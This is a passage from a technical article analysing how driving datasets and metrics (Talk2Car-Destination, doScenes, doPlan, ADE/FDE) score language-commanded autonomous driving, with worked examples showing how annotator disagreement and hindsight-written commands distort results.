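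Pixels also distort distance, because a parking space far away covers a small part of the image and is harder to hit. Rufus and colleagues give this as a reason why stopping and parking had the lowest score of any manoeuvre, 75.12%, compared with 88.23% for following. A top-down map like the one in Talk2Car-Destination doesn't have this problem.

The paper connects its model to a planner that aims for the centre of the predicted region. This works if the region is in one piece, as most of the model's regions are, but could go wrong if it is in two, because the centre might be in neither. The model marked two pieces for the original moped command, one for waiting and one for turning left.

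### The two kerbs

The choice of scoring rule matters a lot. Suppose three people mark where the car should stop for "park near him". Two choose the left kerb, at −4 metres measured sideways from the car's current line, and one chooses the right kerb, at +5 metres. The average is (−4 − 4 + 5)/3 = −1 metre, which is in the road.

For the region column of the table, suppose that a reviewer accepted anything within a metre of a mark.

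| Predicted stop | Distance from the average answer | Mean squared distance from the answers | Mean distance from the answers | Distance from the nearest answer | In the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 m, left kerb | 3 m | 27 m² | 3 m | 0 m | Yes |
| −1 m, in the road | 0 m | 18 m² | 4 m | 3 m | No |
| +5 m, right kerb | 6 m | 54 m² | 6 m | 0 m | Yes |

If the benchmark averages the answers and scores predictions against that average, the only perfect prediction is a position nobody chose. Mean squared distance to the answers has the same flaw. For a prediction x, it equals 18 + (x + 1)², where 18 is the variance of the three answers, which no model can reduce, so it is lowest at the average, x = −1. Plain mean distance works better here because it is lowest at the left kerb, which the majority chose. But if only two people had answered, one for each kerb, every position between the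 kerbs would have had the same mean distance of 4.5 metres.

Scoring by nearest answer gives full marks for a stop at either kerb and an error of three metres for the stop in the road. Talk2Car-Destination uses this rule, which seems reasonable for a car that only has to find one good place. Whether a stop passes still depends on the threshold. The stop in the road is within four metres of the left kerb but not within two, so it passes PA4 and fails PA2.

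The rule also gives a model a perfect score for repeating one annotator's mistake, for example if the person who chose the right-hand kerb was wrong. Adding annotators can only bring the nearest answer closer, so a benchmark with ten answers per command is easier than one with three, and their scores are not comparable.

Scoring by region accepts a stop at either kerb and rejects one in the road between them. It can also accept places that none of the three people chose, and it gives no extra credit for the more popular kerb. The result depends on where the annotators draw the region's edges, and a car that stops 10 centimetres outside fails just like one that stops in the middle of a junction.

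**Scoring by probability.** Here the model states how likely each position is, and the score is the average of −log p over the three answers, with lower being better. Consider three models:

- One puts a hump with a standard deviation of one metre at each kerb, with two thirds of the probability on the left. It scores 1.56.
- One uses a single wide hump centred on −1 metre, with a standard deviation of 4.24 metres to match the spread of the answers. It scores 2.86.
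- One puts a single hump with a standard deviation of one metre at the left kerb. It scores 14.42, because it considered the third person's answer almost impossible.

This rule rewards a model for predicting how people's answers vary, not for choosing a good place to stop. The second model, whose best guess is in the road, easily beats the third, which would have parked properly. Even the first model could lead to a bad stop if the planner used the mean of its distribution, which is also −1 metre. The planner would have to aim for one of the peaks.

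PDPC is trained with the probability rule but scored by the nearest answer. Keeping only the 32 heaviest humps, which Grujicic and colleagues present mainly as a way to remove outliers, improved all four of PDPC's scores. They also show that keeping fewer humps, eight in their example, can remove some of the destinations that the full model predicted as possible. If one of those is a valid alternative, nearest-answer scoring does not penalize its loss, but a probability score could penalize it heavily.

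A region is probably the best of the four for judging where a car stops, provided someone has marked it carefully on a map and not in an image. A probability score is more useful for a system that has to recognise when a command leaves the choice open, perhaps so it can ask the passenger.

### From destinations to paths

A 2022 paper in IEEE Access extends Talk2Car from destinations to whole paths, which gives people more to disagree about. Two people who choose the same parking space may differ on whether to pass a slow cyclist or stay behind, and the average of their paths could run into the cyclist.

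With several reference paths, "nearest" can also mean two things. For a predicted path with positions x(t) at T moments, and reference paths y(j,t), a benchmark could use either of these:

minⱼ (1/T) · Σₜ ‖x(t) − y(j,t)‖

(1/T) · Σₜ minⱼ ‖x(t) − y(j,t)‖

The upper formula uses the one reference path that fits best overall, so the car has to stick to one person's plan to get a low error. The lower one uses whichever path is nearest at each moment, so a car could start to overtake along one path, drop back to the other halfway through, and still have an error close to zero.

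*Ground then Navigate* (2022) combines regions with paths in CARLA-NAV, a dataset of simulated drives with commands of up to three manoeuvres, such as turning right and then parking near the bus stand. Each of its 83,297 video frames has a marked region, which is either the final destination or a stage on the way there, and one plausible path for the next few frames. The region can allow for several good answers even though the path shows only one. Because every frame is marked, the region can also change as the traffic moves, which isn't possible with the single images in Talk2Car-RegSeg.

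### Why the answers differ

The lone mark on the right in the kerb example has at least three possible explanations. The command may allow either side. The person may have a preference that the others don't share, such as not making a friend cross the road. Or the mark may be a mistake. Talk2Car's scenes come from Boston and Singapore, where traffic keeps to opposite sides, so a worker used to one city's rules could easily pick the wrong kerb in the other.

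How to score the command depends on why the workers disagreed. If the command is vague, both kerbs should count. If one worker's mark is a mistake, the researchers should remove it. If the workers prefer different kerbs, the correct one depends on who is in the car, and accepting either would let the car ignore what its passenger wants. None of the three workers was that passenger; they were interpreting a sentence someone else had written.

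The three marks look the same in all of these cases, so researchers would need to go back to the workers. They could show each worker the others' marks and ask whether those are also acceptable. If everyone accepts both kerbs, the command is vague. If workers reject the other kerb and choose their own again a week later, they probably have different preferences. If someone withdraws a mark, it was a mistake. Neither of the 2021 papers reports a check like this.

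Grujicic and colleagues don't report how far apart the three marks usually are, which makes their results hard to interpret. For example, PDPC with 32 humps put 44.81% of its points within two metres of a mark for changing lanes to the left, 29.14% for parking and only 16.83% for overtaking. The model may be bad at overtaking, but the workers may also have placed their marks far apart, because "overtake that van" doesn't say how far past the van the car should go.

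The dataset includes all three marks for each command, so anyone could work out a human score. One simple method is to treat each worker in turn as a model and measure the distance from their mark to the nearest of the other two. In the kerb example the distances are 0, 0 and 9 metres, an average of 3. For a fair comparison, the models would also have to be scored against two marks at a time. Doing this for all 2,439 test commands would show whether PDPC's median error of 4.39 metres is poor or close to what people manage.

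Talk2Car-RegSeg provides even less information about disagreement, because its reviewers sent regions back until at least two of them approved, and the finished region doesn't show what they disagreed about. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) had four people annotate the same recorded drives with commands, but doesn't yet report how well they agreed.

### Are three annotators enough?

Three people are enough to settle the intent of most commands, particularly if the difficult ones get extra votes. Three are probably enough to rank models by their average error over 2,439 commands, because much of the random variation from who answered which command averages out. It wouldn't average out for a model that consistently picks a valid but less popular choice.

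Three annotators are too few to show all the good answers to a command. If one person in five would choose the right-hand kerb, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of the three annotators does. A car that stops there would then be nine metres from the nearest answer. With ten annotators, the chance that none chooses that kerb falls to 11%.

Three answers are also too few to show reliably how popular each choice is. If two out of three people choose the left kerb, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who would choose it runs from about 9% to 99%. A model trained on thousands of commands can learn general habits, such as which kerb people tend to prefer, but a probability score for any single command is mostly noise.

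Using ten annotators for every command would be expensive. It would be cheaper to add annotators only where the first three disagree, as Grujicic and colleagues did for intent. That would help with commands like the kerb example but would miss those where the first three agreed by chance. Asking each annotator to mark every place they would accept, not just their favourite, might be better value, because a single careful annotator could then mark both kerbs.

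## What can commands written after the drive show?

Annotators for Talk2Car-Destination started with a command and marked where the car should go, while doScenes annotators watched a logged drive and wrote a command that could have led to it. Each doScenes command therefore comes with a complete recorded path through a real street. But the driver never heard the command, which limits what a comparison with that path can prove.

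### The taxi test

Roy and colleagues built doScenes by dividing the 1,000 nuScenes drives, played back as 12-second clips, among five annotators. Following the taxi test, the annotators wrote in their own words what a passenger would have had to say to get the driving shown. They could write several commands for one clip. One command is "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction."

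Annotators had to guess what a taxi driver does by default in order to decide when to leave a command blank. One annotator might expect any driver to go round a parked lorry and write nothing, while another might write "go round the lorry".

Tags also show whether each command refers to something static or dynamic. "Stop at the blue sign" gets the static tag, and "follow the white van" gets the dynamic tag. A command can have both tags or neither. Researchers can use the tags to test a model only on commands it has the inputs for. A planner whose only input is a map, for example, could carry out "turn left" but could not find a white van.

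Roy and colleagues note that the commands describe where the car goes but give little information about its speed or driving style. They also note that a clip can continue after the car has carried out the command. For example, a car that turns left in the first five seconds may spend the other seven on an unrelated stretch of road. They suggest that only the first part of the path may be a fair test in such cases, but the annotations don't mark where that part ends.

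### How many commands doScenes contains

Most scenes in doScenes have only one or two annotations, according to the doScenes paper. That fits an average of 2.45 per scene better than one of 3.9, which supports the idea that the higher published total, 3,924, includes blank annotations and the lower one, 2,450, doesn't.

Even fewer commands are useful for testing. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* kept only 1,423 of the 3,924 annotations, or 36%, because the rest did not ask for any change in the car's motion. If the 2,450 figure counts every written command, the filter removed about 1,000 of those as well as the blanks. The removed commands may be ones like "keep going straight", since the paper gives driving straight on as an example of what it left out. The filter makes sense for testing whether words can change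 a path, but it also removes cases where the car should carry on as before, so a model that overreacts to everything the passenger says would lose fewer points.

The same paper reports six annotators instead of five. It says 64.2% of annotations refer to nothing in the scene, 23.5% have the static tag, 11.1% have the dynamic tag and 6.8% have both. These shares are only a rough guide, because they add up to 105.6%, or to 92% if the static and dynamic shares already include annotations with both tags.

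### Longer drives in doPlan

A 12-second clip is too short for, say, a command to stay in one lane past some roadworks and then move over for the next exit. For doPlan, published in September 2026, Roy and colleagues applied the taxi test to the longer recordings in nuPlan's training set.

They chose the stretches of driving at random. For a recording of T seconds, a program picked a window length d and then a start time s:

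d ~ Uniform(30, T)

s ~ Uniform(0, T − d)

In a 150-second recording, for example, windows average 90 seconds, and a 90-second window must start in the first minute. Every window longer than 75 seconds includes the middle of the recording, but few include the opening seconds, so the dataset covers the middle of recordings more heavily. Windows can overlap, and they total 169.1 hours over 50.9 hours of distinct driving, so the commands cover each hour more than three times on average.

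The 19 annotators saw eight camera views and a map with a compass, but not what others had written for the same drive. They made 6,549 submissions, of which 1,395 were blank, leaving 5,154 commands. Roy and colleagues removed duplicates and broken records but did not have a second person review every command.

| | doScenes | doPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of drives | nuScenes | nuPlan |
| Length shown to the annotator | 12 s | 30 to 508.8 s (median 80.4 s) |
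| Written commands | 2,450 | 5,154 |
| Annotators | 5 or 6 | 19 |
| Refers to nothing in the scene | 64.2% | 15.2% |
| Static reference | 23.5% | 53.3% |
| Dynamic reference | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Both | 6.8% | 18.5% |

The doScenes percentages are out of all 3,924 annotations, probably including the blank ones. Since a blank annotation can't mention the surroundings, the gap between 64.2% and 15.2% probably overstates how much more often doPlan's annotators mentioned them.

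Longer windows produced longer commands. In the shortest fifth of the windows, commands average 9.8 words, and 28.8% have several steps. In the longest fifth, they average 27.8 words, and 62.6% have several steps. Roy and colleagues counted a command as having several steps if it contained more than one sentence or the word "then". This measure is crude, because "Turn left. Watch out for the cyclist" would count too.

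Roy and colleagues also tested whether the extra footage was relevant to the commands. They trained a matcher, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, to recognise which command belongs to which video. For each drive, the matcher ranked the real command alongside 99 from other recordings.

| Video shown to the matcher | Real command ranked first | Real command in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 s | 13.9% | 52.2% |
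| First 15 s | 14.9% | 55.5% |
| First 30 s | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| First 60 s | 17.8% | 59.9% |
| Whole window | 23.1% | 68.6% |

Random guessing would put the real command first 1% of the time. Using only the window's length scored 2.7%, and CLIP without the extra training scored 3.5%. The rise from 13.9% to 23.1% is good evidence that many commands refer to things that happen well into the drive.

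This result isn't evidence that the commands would have produced the drives. A plain summary such as "the car turned left after the hotel" might do as well on this test, because the matcher only has to recognise a description. Some of the gain may also come from scenery, because the 99 wrong commands are all from other recordings. A matcher that detects a hotel can favour a command that mentions one without identifying the car's route.

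### The missing counterfactual

The "do" operator that gave doScenes its name comes from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a method for working out what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. Let L be the command and A the car's path. Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities:

P(A = left turn | L = "turn left")

P(A = left turn | do(L = "turn left"))

The upper quantity is the share of left turns among drives that happen to come with the command "turn left". The lower quantity is what that share would be if someone gave the command in every scene, whatever the driver was otherwise going to do. A passenger cares about the lower quantity because it measures whether the command makes the car turn left.

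In doScenes, the upper probability is close to 100% by design, since an annotator writes "turn left" only after seeing the car turn left. The dataset can't supply the lower one, because of the order in which things happened:

1. A driver drove a route for reasons of their own, and the car recorded the path A.
2. An annotator watched the recording and wrote L to fit A.
3. A researcher gives a model the camera images and L, as if a passenger had spoken before the drive.
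4. A program compares the model's path with A.

Annotators based each command on the path the car had already taken, so the command could not have affected that path. If an annotator had mistakenly written "turn right" for a left turn, the recorded car would still have turned left. Roy and colleagues do not claim that the commands caused the drives; they describe them as emulating commands that would. Testing whether a command changes the drive requires at least two drives from the same starting point, with different commands or with a command in only one of them. doScenes and doPlan have only one drive per starting point.

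A planner that ignores language can still match the recorded path. Suppose that in 80 of 100 scenes the road layout or the car's current motion leaves only one sensible path, and that in the other 20 the car could turn left or right. A planner that never reads the command gets the 80 right and guesses about 10 of the other 20, so it scores about 90, while a planner that follows every command scores 100. The ability being tested therefore changes the score by only about 10 points. If the score is instead an average distance from the recorded path in metres, ordinary errors in speed could hide the difference.

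Giving both commands in each of the 20 open scenes would completely separate the two planners, because a single path can't go both left and right. This test would need a way to judge the turn the driver didn't make, which a simulator can provide but a recording can't. In the doPlan paper, Roy and colleagues reversed some commands, changing "right lane" to "left lane", to see whether models' paths changed. However, they had no recorded path for the reversed command, and they warn that the reversed manoeuvre may be impossible in some scenes.

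Writing commands after the drive also means that refusals hardly appear. Each command describes something a human driver chose to do and managed to do, so "turn left" never appears where a left turn would hit a wall. A blank annotation means that the passenger had no request, not that the driver declined one. A model that obeys every command can therefore score as well as one that would refuse a dangerous request. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer call this an "always-act" bias in their own test, and acknowledge that it can make a model look more capable than it is.

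### What the annotators knew and when they knew it

The annotators had seen how the drive ended. In the doScenes example with the road obstruction, a passenger speaking before the left turn might not have been able to see the obstruction yet. doPlan's annotators could replay a window of several minutes before writing.

Roy and colleagues reply that this doesn't make a command implausible, since passengers often know the route and its landmarks. That is reasonable for "turn left after the petrol station", but less convincing for "stop behind the white van" if the van doesn't appear for another minute. The dataset doesn't separate what a passenger could have known from what only a viewer of the recording could know. A second annotator could do much of this by marking whether each thing in the command is visible in the opening frames.

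Neither dataset records when the passenger would have spoken. The doPlan paper warns against treating the start of the window as that moment, but a test has to give the model the command at some point. Roy and colleagues used the earliest point with enough sensor history, which was the start of the window in 85% of cases. For the 2,161 commands that they could match to a turn, a stop or a straight crossing of a junction, the manoeuvre began a median of 24.6 seconds after that point.

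A command's meaning can depend on the missing time. Suppose a car passes two intersections and turns left at the third, and the annotator writes "turn left at the next intersection". The command is correct if the passenger speaks just after the second intersection. But a model that receives it at the start of the window should turn at the first, and the test would count that as an error.

Mi3 Lab's *doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge*, a 2026 competition run by the group behind both datasets, describes the commands as "privileged information". Entrants predict the next six seconds of driving from the past two seconds of motion, camera images, a map and the command. The organisers measure the benefit of language by how much closer the prediction gets to the recorded path when the command is included. Using the commands this way is fair, because real commands also reveal something about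 where the car will go. But a gain on this measure can only show that the command helped the model predict what the driver did, since a model that uses the command as a hint about someone else's plans could score as well as one that treats it as a request.

### The case for hindsight commands

The doScenes paper calls its commands "only a proxy for a true signal" and asks future researchers to record what people really say. Roy and colleagues chose the proxy because of the cost of recording real commands, which takes a car with a full set of sensors and cabin microphones, followed by expensive labelling of everything in the street. nuScenes already provided the sensor data and labels, but not the cabin audio. The earlier command data for LMDrive came from a simulator and used 56 types of command. doScenes improved on it by using real streets and free wording.

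The missing counterfactual is also less of a problem for training than for testing. If a model sees thousands of junctions, some where the command is "turn left" and the car turns left, and others where it is "go straight" and the car goes straight, the easiest way to predict the path is to use the command, so it matters little that someone wrote it afterwards. But the model still has little reason to use the command where the images are enough to predict the path, and it can't learn when to refuse.

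For testing, hindsight commands can show that a model fails to use language that would help. If the recorded driver could easily have gone either way, and the model does no better with the command than without it, something is wrong with the model or the command. The recordings might also partly replace the missing drive. When several cars enter a junction from the same lane and leave in different directions, each has a real path and could have its own command. The traffic would differ, so the comparison wouldn't be exact, but it would need no simulator. Neither paper reports trying this.

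### Turning descriptions into advice

Before doScenes, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) had already turned descriptions of drives into commands in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*. They showed annotators 5,675 clips, about 20 seconds each, and asked them to describe what the driver did and what the driver should watch out for, as a driving instructor might. They then changed sentences like "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" to "Go straight and stop at an intersection". The resulting dataset, HAD, has 25,549 descriptions of actions and 20,080 of things to watch for.

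Kim and colleagues call these sentences advice rather than commands. They consider commands risky because a passenger may not be paying attention to the road, and they think the car should stay mainly in charge. To prepare their model for passengers who say nothing, they added a copy of the training data in which a "no advice" placeholder replaced the text. The recorded drives stayed the same, so the model learned to drive the same way with or without advice. That is sensible for a safety reminder such as "there is a pedestrian crossing", but not for a command, since a passenger who asks for a left turn wants something different from one who says nothing.

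Kim and colleagues' results show that a model may need little advice at test time. A model without advice had a median speed error of 3.98 km/h. Training and testing with sentences about what to watch for reduced this to 3.28 km/h. Another version was trained to look at the same things with or without the sentences, and its error was 3.36 km/h when they were withheld at test time, so almost all of the benefit remained. The sentences had mostly taught the model where to look. Sentences about the driver's actions reduced the median steering error from 3.92 to 3.53 degrees but raised the speed error to 4.25 km/h.

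### Commands written by machines

A program can also write the text after the drive. In *CoVLA*, Arai, Miwa and colleagues (2024) captioned 10,000 30-second clips of driving around Tokyo this way. Rules turned the car's speed, acceleration, path curvature and surroundings into sentences, and a video model added details such as possible hazards. The video model captioned the whole dataset in less than a day on eight graphics processors. However, it described things that weren't there, including a wooden fence, and sometimes confused left and right, which in a command would send the car the wrong way.

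CoVLA's captions describe the drive ("the ego vehicle is moving straight at a moderate speed") rather than command it, but an experiment with them shows how much text written afterwards can reveal about the car's path. Arai and colleagues trained a model to write a caption from one image and the car's speed, then predict the path for the next three seconds. With the model's own captions, the ADE was 0.955 metres and the error at the end of the three seconds was 2.239 metres. With the dataset's captions, these fell to 0.814 and 1.655 metres. The largest errors came when the model's caption got words such as "deceleration" or "left" wrong, which Arai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling a driver's intention from a single image. The dataset's captions could supply that intention because the rules for writing them used the car's recorded motion.

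Zuo and colleagues used a vision-language model to write the commands in InstructScene, the dataset for the Vega model. For each command, they gave it 14 images at half-second intervals, ten of them taken after the moment of the command, and had it describe the scene and the car's behaviour first. Such models are poor at judging the motion of the car carrying the camera, so a set of rules supplied hints based on the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. This produced commands for 85,109 training scenes and 12,144 test scenes.

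The test commands therefore also contain information from the five seconds after the point where the model has to plan. Zuo and colleagues compare Vega's driving scores with those of planners that had no such commands and take the results as a sign that Vega follows commands robustly. The comparison can't support that, because the scores measure general driving quality and Vega had extra information about the human driver's plan. Their examples of Vega speeding up or slowing down in the same scene under different commands are better evidence, but they give only a handful.

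Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes Learning to Drive (L2D), a dataset from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. Yaak generated the commands in the style of a navigation device, using the car's GPS trace, map data and a language model. It didn't use what the instructors said, although driving lessons seem an ideal source of real commands because instructors tell learners what to do before they do it. L2D also includes learners' drives with known mistakes, and Yaak plans to add written explanations of what went wrong. These drives could provide examples of commands carried out badly, which recordings of competent drivers rarely offer.

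### Recording the words before the turn

*Automated Data Curation Using GPS & NLP to Generate Instruction-Action Pairs* (Roque, Maquiling and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory as doScenes, tests a low-cost way to collect commands given before the driver acts. The researchers drove five routes in California and collected 233 spoken navigation commands from Apple Maps, Google Maps and Waze. In a demonstration of the full system, a single phone recorded the road, the car's position and the app's voice. Speech-recognition software then transcribed each command and noted when the app spoke it.

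| Data | Where the words come from | Amount of text | Did the words come before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doScenes | People who had watched the drive | 2,450 commands | No |
| doPlan | People who had watched the drive | 5,154 commands | No |
| HAD | People's descriptions, partly reworded as orders | 45,629 descriptions | No |
| CoVLA | Rules and a video model | 6 million captions, one per video frame | No |
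| InstructScene | A vision-language model with hints from rules | Commands for 97,253 scenes | No |
| Navigation-app pilot | Apps speaking during the drive | 233 commands | Yes |

Each of these commands was spoken at a specific time, and the driver heard it before acting, so it plausibly caused the turn, although a driver who already knew the way might have turned anyway. The apps' vocabulary is narrow. Roque and colleagues sorted the commands into eight types, which cover things like turns, road names, distances and fixed objects, but not moving objects. An app can give the command "at the stop sign, turn right" but not "let that cyclist go first". Each drive still shows only what happened after one command, not what the driver would have done after a different one.

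## Does staying close to the human driver's path show that a command was followed?

Staying close to the human driver's path does not by itself show that a command was followed. doScenes and doPlan have only one recorded path for each command, so researchers usually score a model by how far its path is from that recording. But a model can stay close to the recording while ignoring the passenger's command, or end up further from it while following the command.

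### Two measures of distance

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted positions ŷ and the recorded positions y at T moments. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last of those moments.

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

Papers that test planners on nuScenes usually call a plan's distance from the human driver's path "L2 error" and report it at one, two and three seconds. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the simulator of that name, warns that research groups have computed L2 error differently, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

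Suppose a passenger says "change to the left lane", and the lanes are 3.5 metres apart. The human driver in the recording waits three seconds and then moves over. The car's distance to the left of its original line of travel, sampled once a second for five seconds, is 0, 0, 0, 1.75 and 3.5 metres. The table compares four planners with that recording. All but the last make the same forward progress as the human.

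| Planner | Metres to the left, each second | ADE | FDE | ADE over the first 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.05 m | 3.5 m | 0 m |
| Changes lane promptly | 0, 1.75, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.40 m | 0 m | 1.75 m |
| Moves to the right instead | 0, 0, 0, −1.75, −3.5 | 2.10 m | 7.0 m | 0 m |
| Copies the human but drives 1 m/s slower | 0, 0, 0, 1.75, 3.5 | 3.00 m | 5.0 m | 2.00 m |

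The planner that ignores the command has errors of 0, 0, 0, 1.75 and 3.5 metres, which average 1.05. The planner that follows the command sooner than the human driver has errors of 0, 1.75, 3.5, 1.75 and 0 metres, which average 1.40. It therefore gets the worse score, even though it did what the passenger asked.

FDE ranks those two correctly, but only because the human finished the lane change within the five seconds. With a three-second horizon, the planner that ignores the command and the one that moves the wrong way both get perfect scores on both measures. FDE also doesn't measure how the car reached its final position. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) add in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* that ADE treats each position separately, so it misses sudden jumps in speed or direction between consecutive positions.

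The slow planner has the worst ADE, although it changed lane exactly when the human did. Driving 3.6 km/h slower added almost three times as much error as ignoring the passenger would have. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) deals with this by reporting errors along and across the road separately, and by testing lane changes as a separate set. The slow planner's error across the road would be zero, but the prompt planner's would not shrink, because all of its error is across the road.

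### OpenEMMA on doScenes

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer used ADE to test OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built on a general vision-language model. OpenEMMA describes the scene ahead, lists the most important road users and estimates what the car should do next. It then predicts ten steps of speed and curvature, which make a path.

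The researchers ran OpenEMMA on 849 doScenes scenes, first without a command and then once with each command, which they added to the model's prompt as something the passenger had said. In the prompt, they instructed the model to give the passenger's wishes priority unless those wishes were unsafe. For scenes with several commands, they recorded the best, average and worst result.

| Mean ADE | No command | Best command per scene | Average over commands | Worst command per scene |
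|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6,201.443 m | 9.999 m | 78.527 m | 151.420 m |
| Outliers removed | 2.879 m | 2.732 m | 2.929 m | 3.11 m |

The paper's headline result, a 98.7% fall in the mean from 6,201 to 78.5 metres, comes almost entirely from about twenty scenes. A mean of 6,201 metres over 849 scenes adds up to about 5,300 kilometres, so each of those twenty or so scenes must have contributed about 260 kilometres on average. Errors that large are breakdowns of the model, and any method that prevented a few of them would appear to improve driving enormously.

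Preventing these outliers is still useful. In many of them the car should have been waiting, at a red light for example, and the command helped the model keep the car stopped. But the researchers didn't test an irrelevant sentence in place of the command, so it's unclear whether the commands helped because of their meaning or just because they added text.

With the outliers removed, the average command made ADE 1.7% worse. *Vision and Language* (2026), another account of the experiment, describes the filtered result as a modest but consistent improvement. In the figures above, however, only the best command per scene improves ADE, by 5.1%.

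That 5.1% is biased in the model's favour because the researchers could identify the best command only by comparing each path with the recording. If the commands had no effect and OpenEMMA's paths just varied from run to run, two runs on a scene might have ADEs of 2.6 and 3.2 metres. Keeping the better run would give 2.6 instead of the average of 2.9, which looks like an improvement. The model without commands had only one run per scene, but a fair comparison would give it as many runs as there were commands and keep the best one for each scene. Passengers couldn't choose the best wording this way, because they would have to know the path in advance.

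Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer also looked at which commands helped. Commands of up to four words raised ADE from 3.001 to 3.323 metres, while those of 9 to 12 words lowered it from 2.916 to 2.887. Commands that mentioned only moving objects, such as "follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.830 to 2.764 metres, while those that mentioned nothing in the scene raised it from 3.014 to 3.397. The gains are no more than 7 centimetres and may partly reflect how much a longer command reveals about the recorded drive.

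Individual scenes give better evidence that the command affected the model's plan. In one scene, OpenEMMA without a command planned a left turn into oncoming traffic, but it went straight when told to do so once the light turned green. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer acknowledge that ADE alone can't confirm that the model understood or carried out a command.

### Right, wrong and missing commands on doPlan

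Roy and colleagues added the missing control in their doPlan experiments. They tested OpenEMMA, AutoVLA and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo on 4,315 commands. Each model planned from the same sensor data under four conditions: no command, the correct command, an unrelated command from another drive, and a reversed command, in which "right lane" might become "left lane".

| Model | No command | Correct | Unrelated | Reversed |
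|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.342 m | 3.307 m | 3.359 m | 3.340 m |
| AutoVLA | 2.663 m | 2.784 m | 2.846 m | 2.872 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.979 m | 2.100 m | 2.106 m | 2.081 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.451 m | 1.834 m | 1.816 m | 1.858 m |

Alpamayo 2.0 was the most accurate model without a command. The correct command made its ADE 26.4% worse, slightly more than an unrelated command from another drive did. Alpamayo 1.5 scored better even with the reversed command than with the correct one. The correct command improved OpenEMMA's score by 1.1%, and if Roy and colleagues had tested only that model, with and without the correct command, they might have credited the gain to the passenger's words. But OpenEMMA's scores in all four conditions are within about 5 centimetres of each other, so the content of the command mattered little.

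However, this table can't show that the models misunderstood the commands, because most of the manoeuvres began after the five seconds of driving that the models predicted. Of the 2,161 manoeuvres that Roy and colleagues could match to a command, only 9.8% began in that time. For a left turn half a minute away, the right plan for the next five seconds is often the same with or without the command. Even a perfect model might therefore gain little on average from the correct command. But Alpamayo 2.0 got 26% worse with it, which suggests that adding any command disturbed its driving.

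### Does the path move in the right direction?

One possible explanation for the similar scores is that the commands barely affected the paths. To check this, Roy and colleagues compared Alpamayo 2.0's predictions with each other instead of with the recording. Their measure, trajectory separation, is the mean distance between the path predicted for the original command and the path predicted for the reversed one, over ten moments half a second apart:

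S = (1/10) · Σₖ ‖p(original, tₖ) − p(reversed, tₖ)‖

Alpamayo 2.0 has a guidance weight, which controls how strongly the command influences the path. Roy and colleagues varied the weight and kept everything else fixed, including the model's written reasoning and random noise. Separation rose steadily from 0.219 metres at a weight of 1 to 0.533 at the default of 3 and 0.679 at 4, so the commands did affect the paths.

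A large separation doesn't show that the car went the right way, because a model that swerved left for "turn right" and right for "turn left" would have as large a separation as a perfect model. Roy and colleagues therefore also checked direction, using commands that asked for a single left or right turn. They matched 612 of these commands to a turn in the recording, but only about 27 of the turns (4.4%) began within five seconds. For those, they counted how often the predicted path ended at least one metre towards the requested side.

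At its default setting, Alpamayo 2.0 went the right way 49.3% of the time with the command and 48.0% without it. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is less than one turn out of 27, so it isn't evidence that the command helped. The test is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since each percentage has a margin of error of almost 20 points. Without the command, the model still went the right way almost half the time, presumably because the road or the car's motion already indicated the turn.

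A larger check used 129 commands for which the recorded car moved at least a metre towards the requested side within five seconds. Alpamayo 2.0 made three predictions for each, and a prediction passed if the original command moved the path to one side and the reversed command moved it to the other. None of the 387 predictions passed at any guidance weight. Roy et al. point out that some of the reversed turns may have been impossible, and a model should not follow a command to turn into a wall. That would explain some of the failures, but to explain them all, the reversed turn would have to be impossible in practically every scene. You et al. later ran paired tests on recordings, using commands they had checked were feasible.

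The last of the doPlan measures, directional response, shows whether a model starts turning too early. It compares the predicted headings θ, with left as positive:

R = d · (θ(original) − θ(reversed))

Here d is +1 if the original command asked for a left turn and −1 if it asked for a right turn. For example, if "turn left" gives a heading of 10 degrees and "turn right" gives −5, then R is 15 degrees. A positive R means the command shifted the path toward the direction it named. Roy and colleagues averaged R over 1,483 turns, grouped by how soon the human driver turned.

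| Time until the turn | OpenEMMA | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2.0 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 s | −0.001 | −0.022 | +0.006 | +0.818 |
| 5–10 s | +0.003 | +0.037 | −0.080 | +0.546 |
| 10–30 s | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.051 | +0.282 |
| 30–60 s | 0.000 | +0.045 | +0.025 | +0.267 |
| Over 60 s | +0.003 | −0.008 | +0.057 | +0.199 |

Only AutoVLA responded clearly to the named direction, and its response grew as the turn approached. The strength of the response is harder to judge because the paper gives no unit. A change of 0.818 degrees would be barely noticeable, while 0.818 radians is about 47 degrees, or roughly half of a right-angle turn.

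AutoVLA still responded when the turn was more than a minute away. Roy and colleagues note that this isn't necessarily a mistake, as a driver may move into the correct lane well in advance. But it could help explain why AutoVLA's ADE got worse with the correct command, even though it responded most to the command's direction. For most of these commands, the recorded car was still going straight.

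### Good scores without looking at the road

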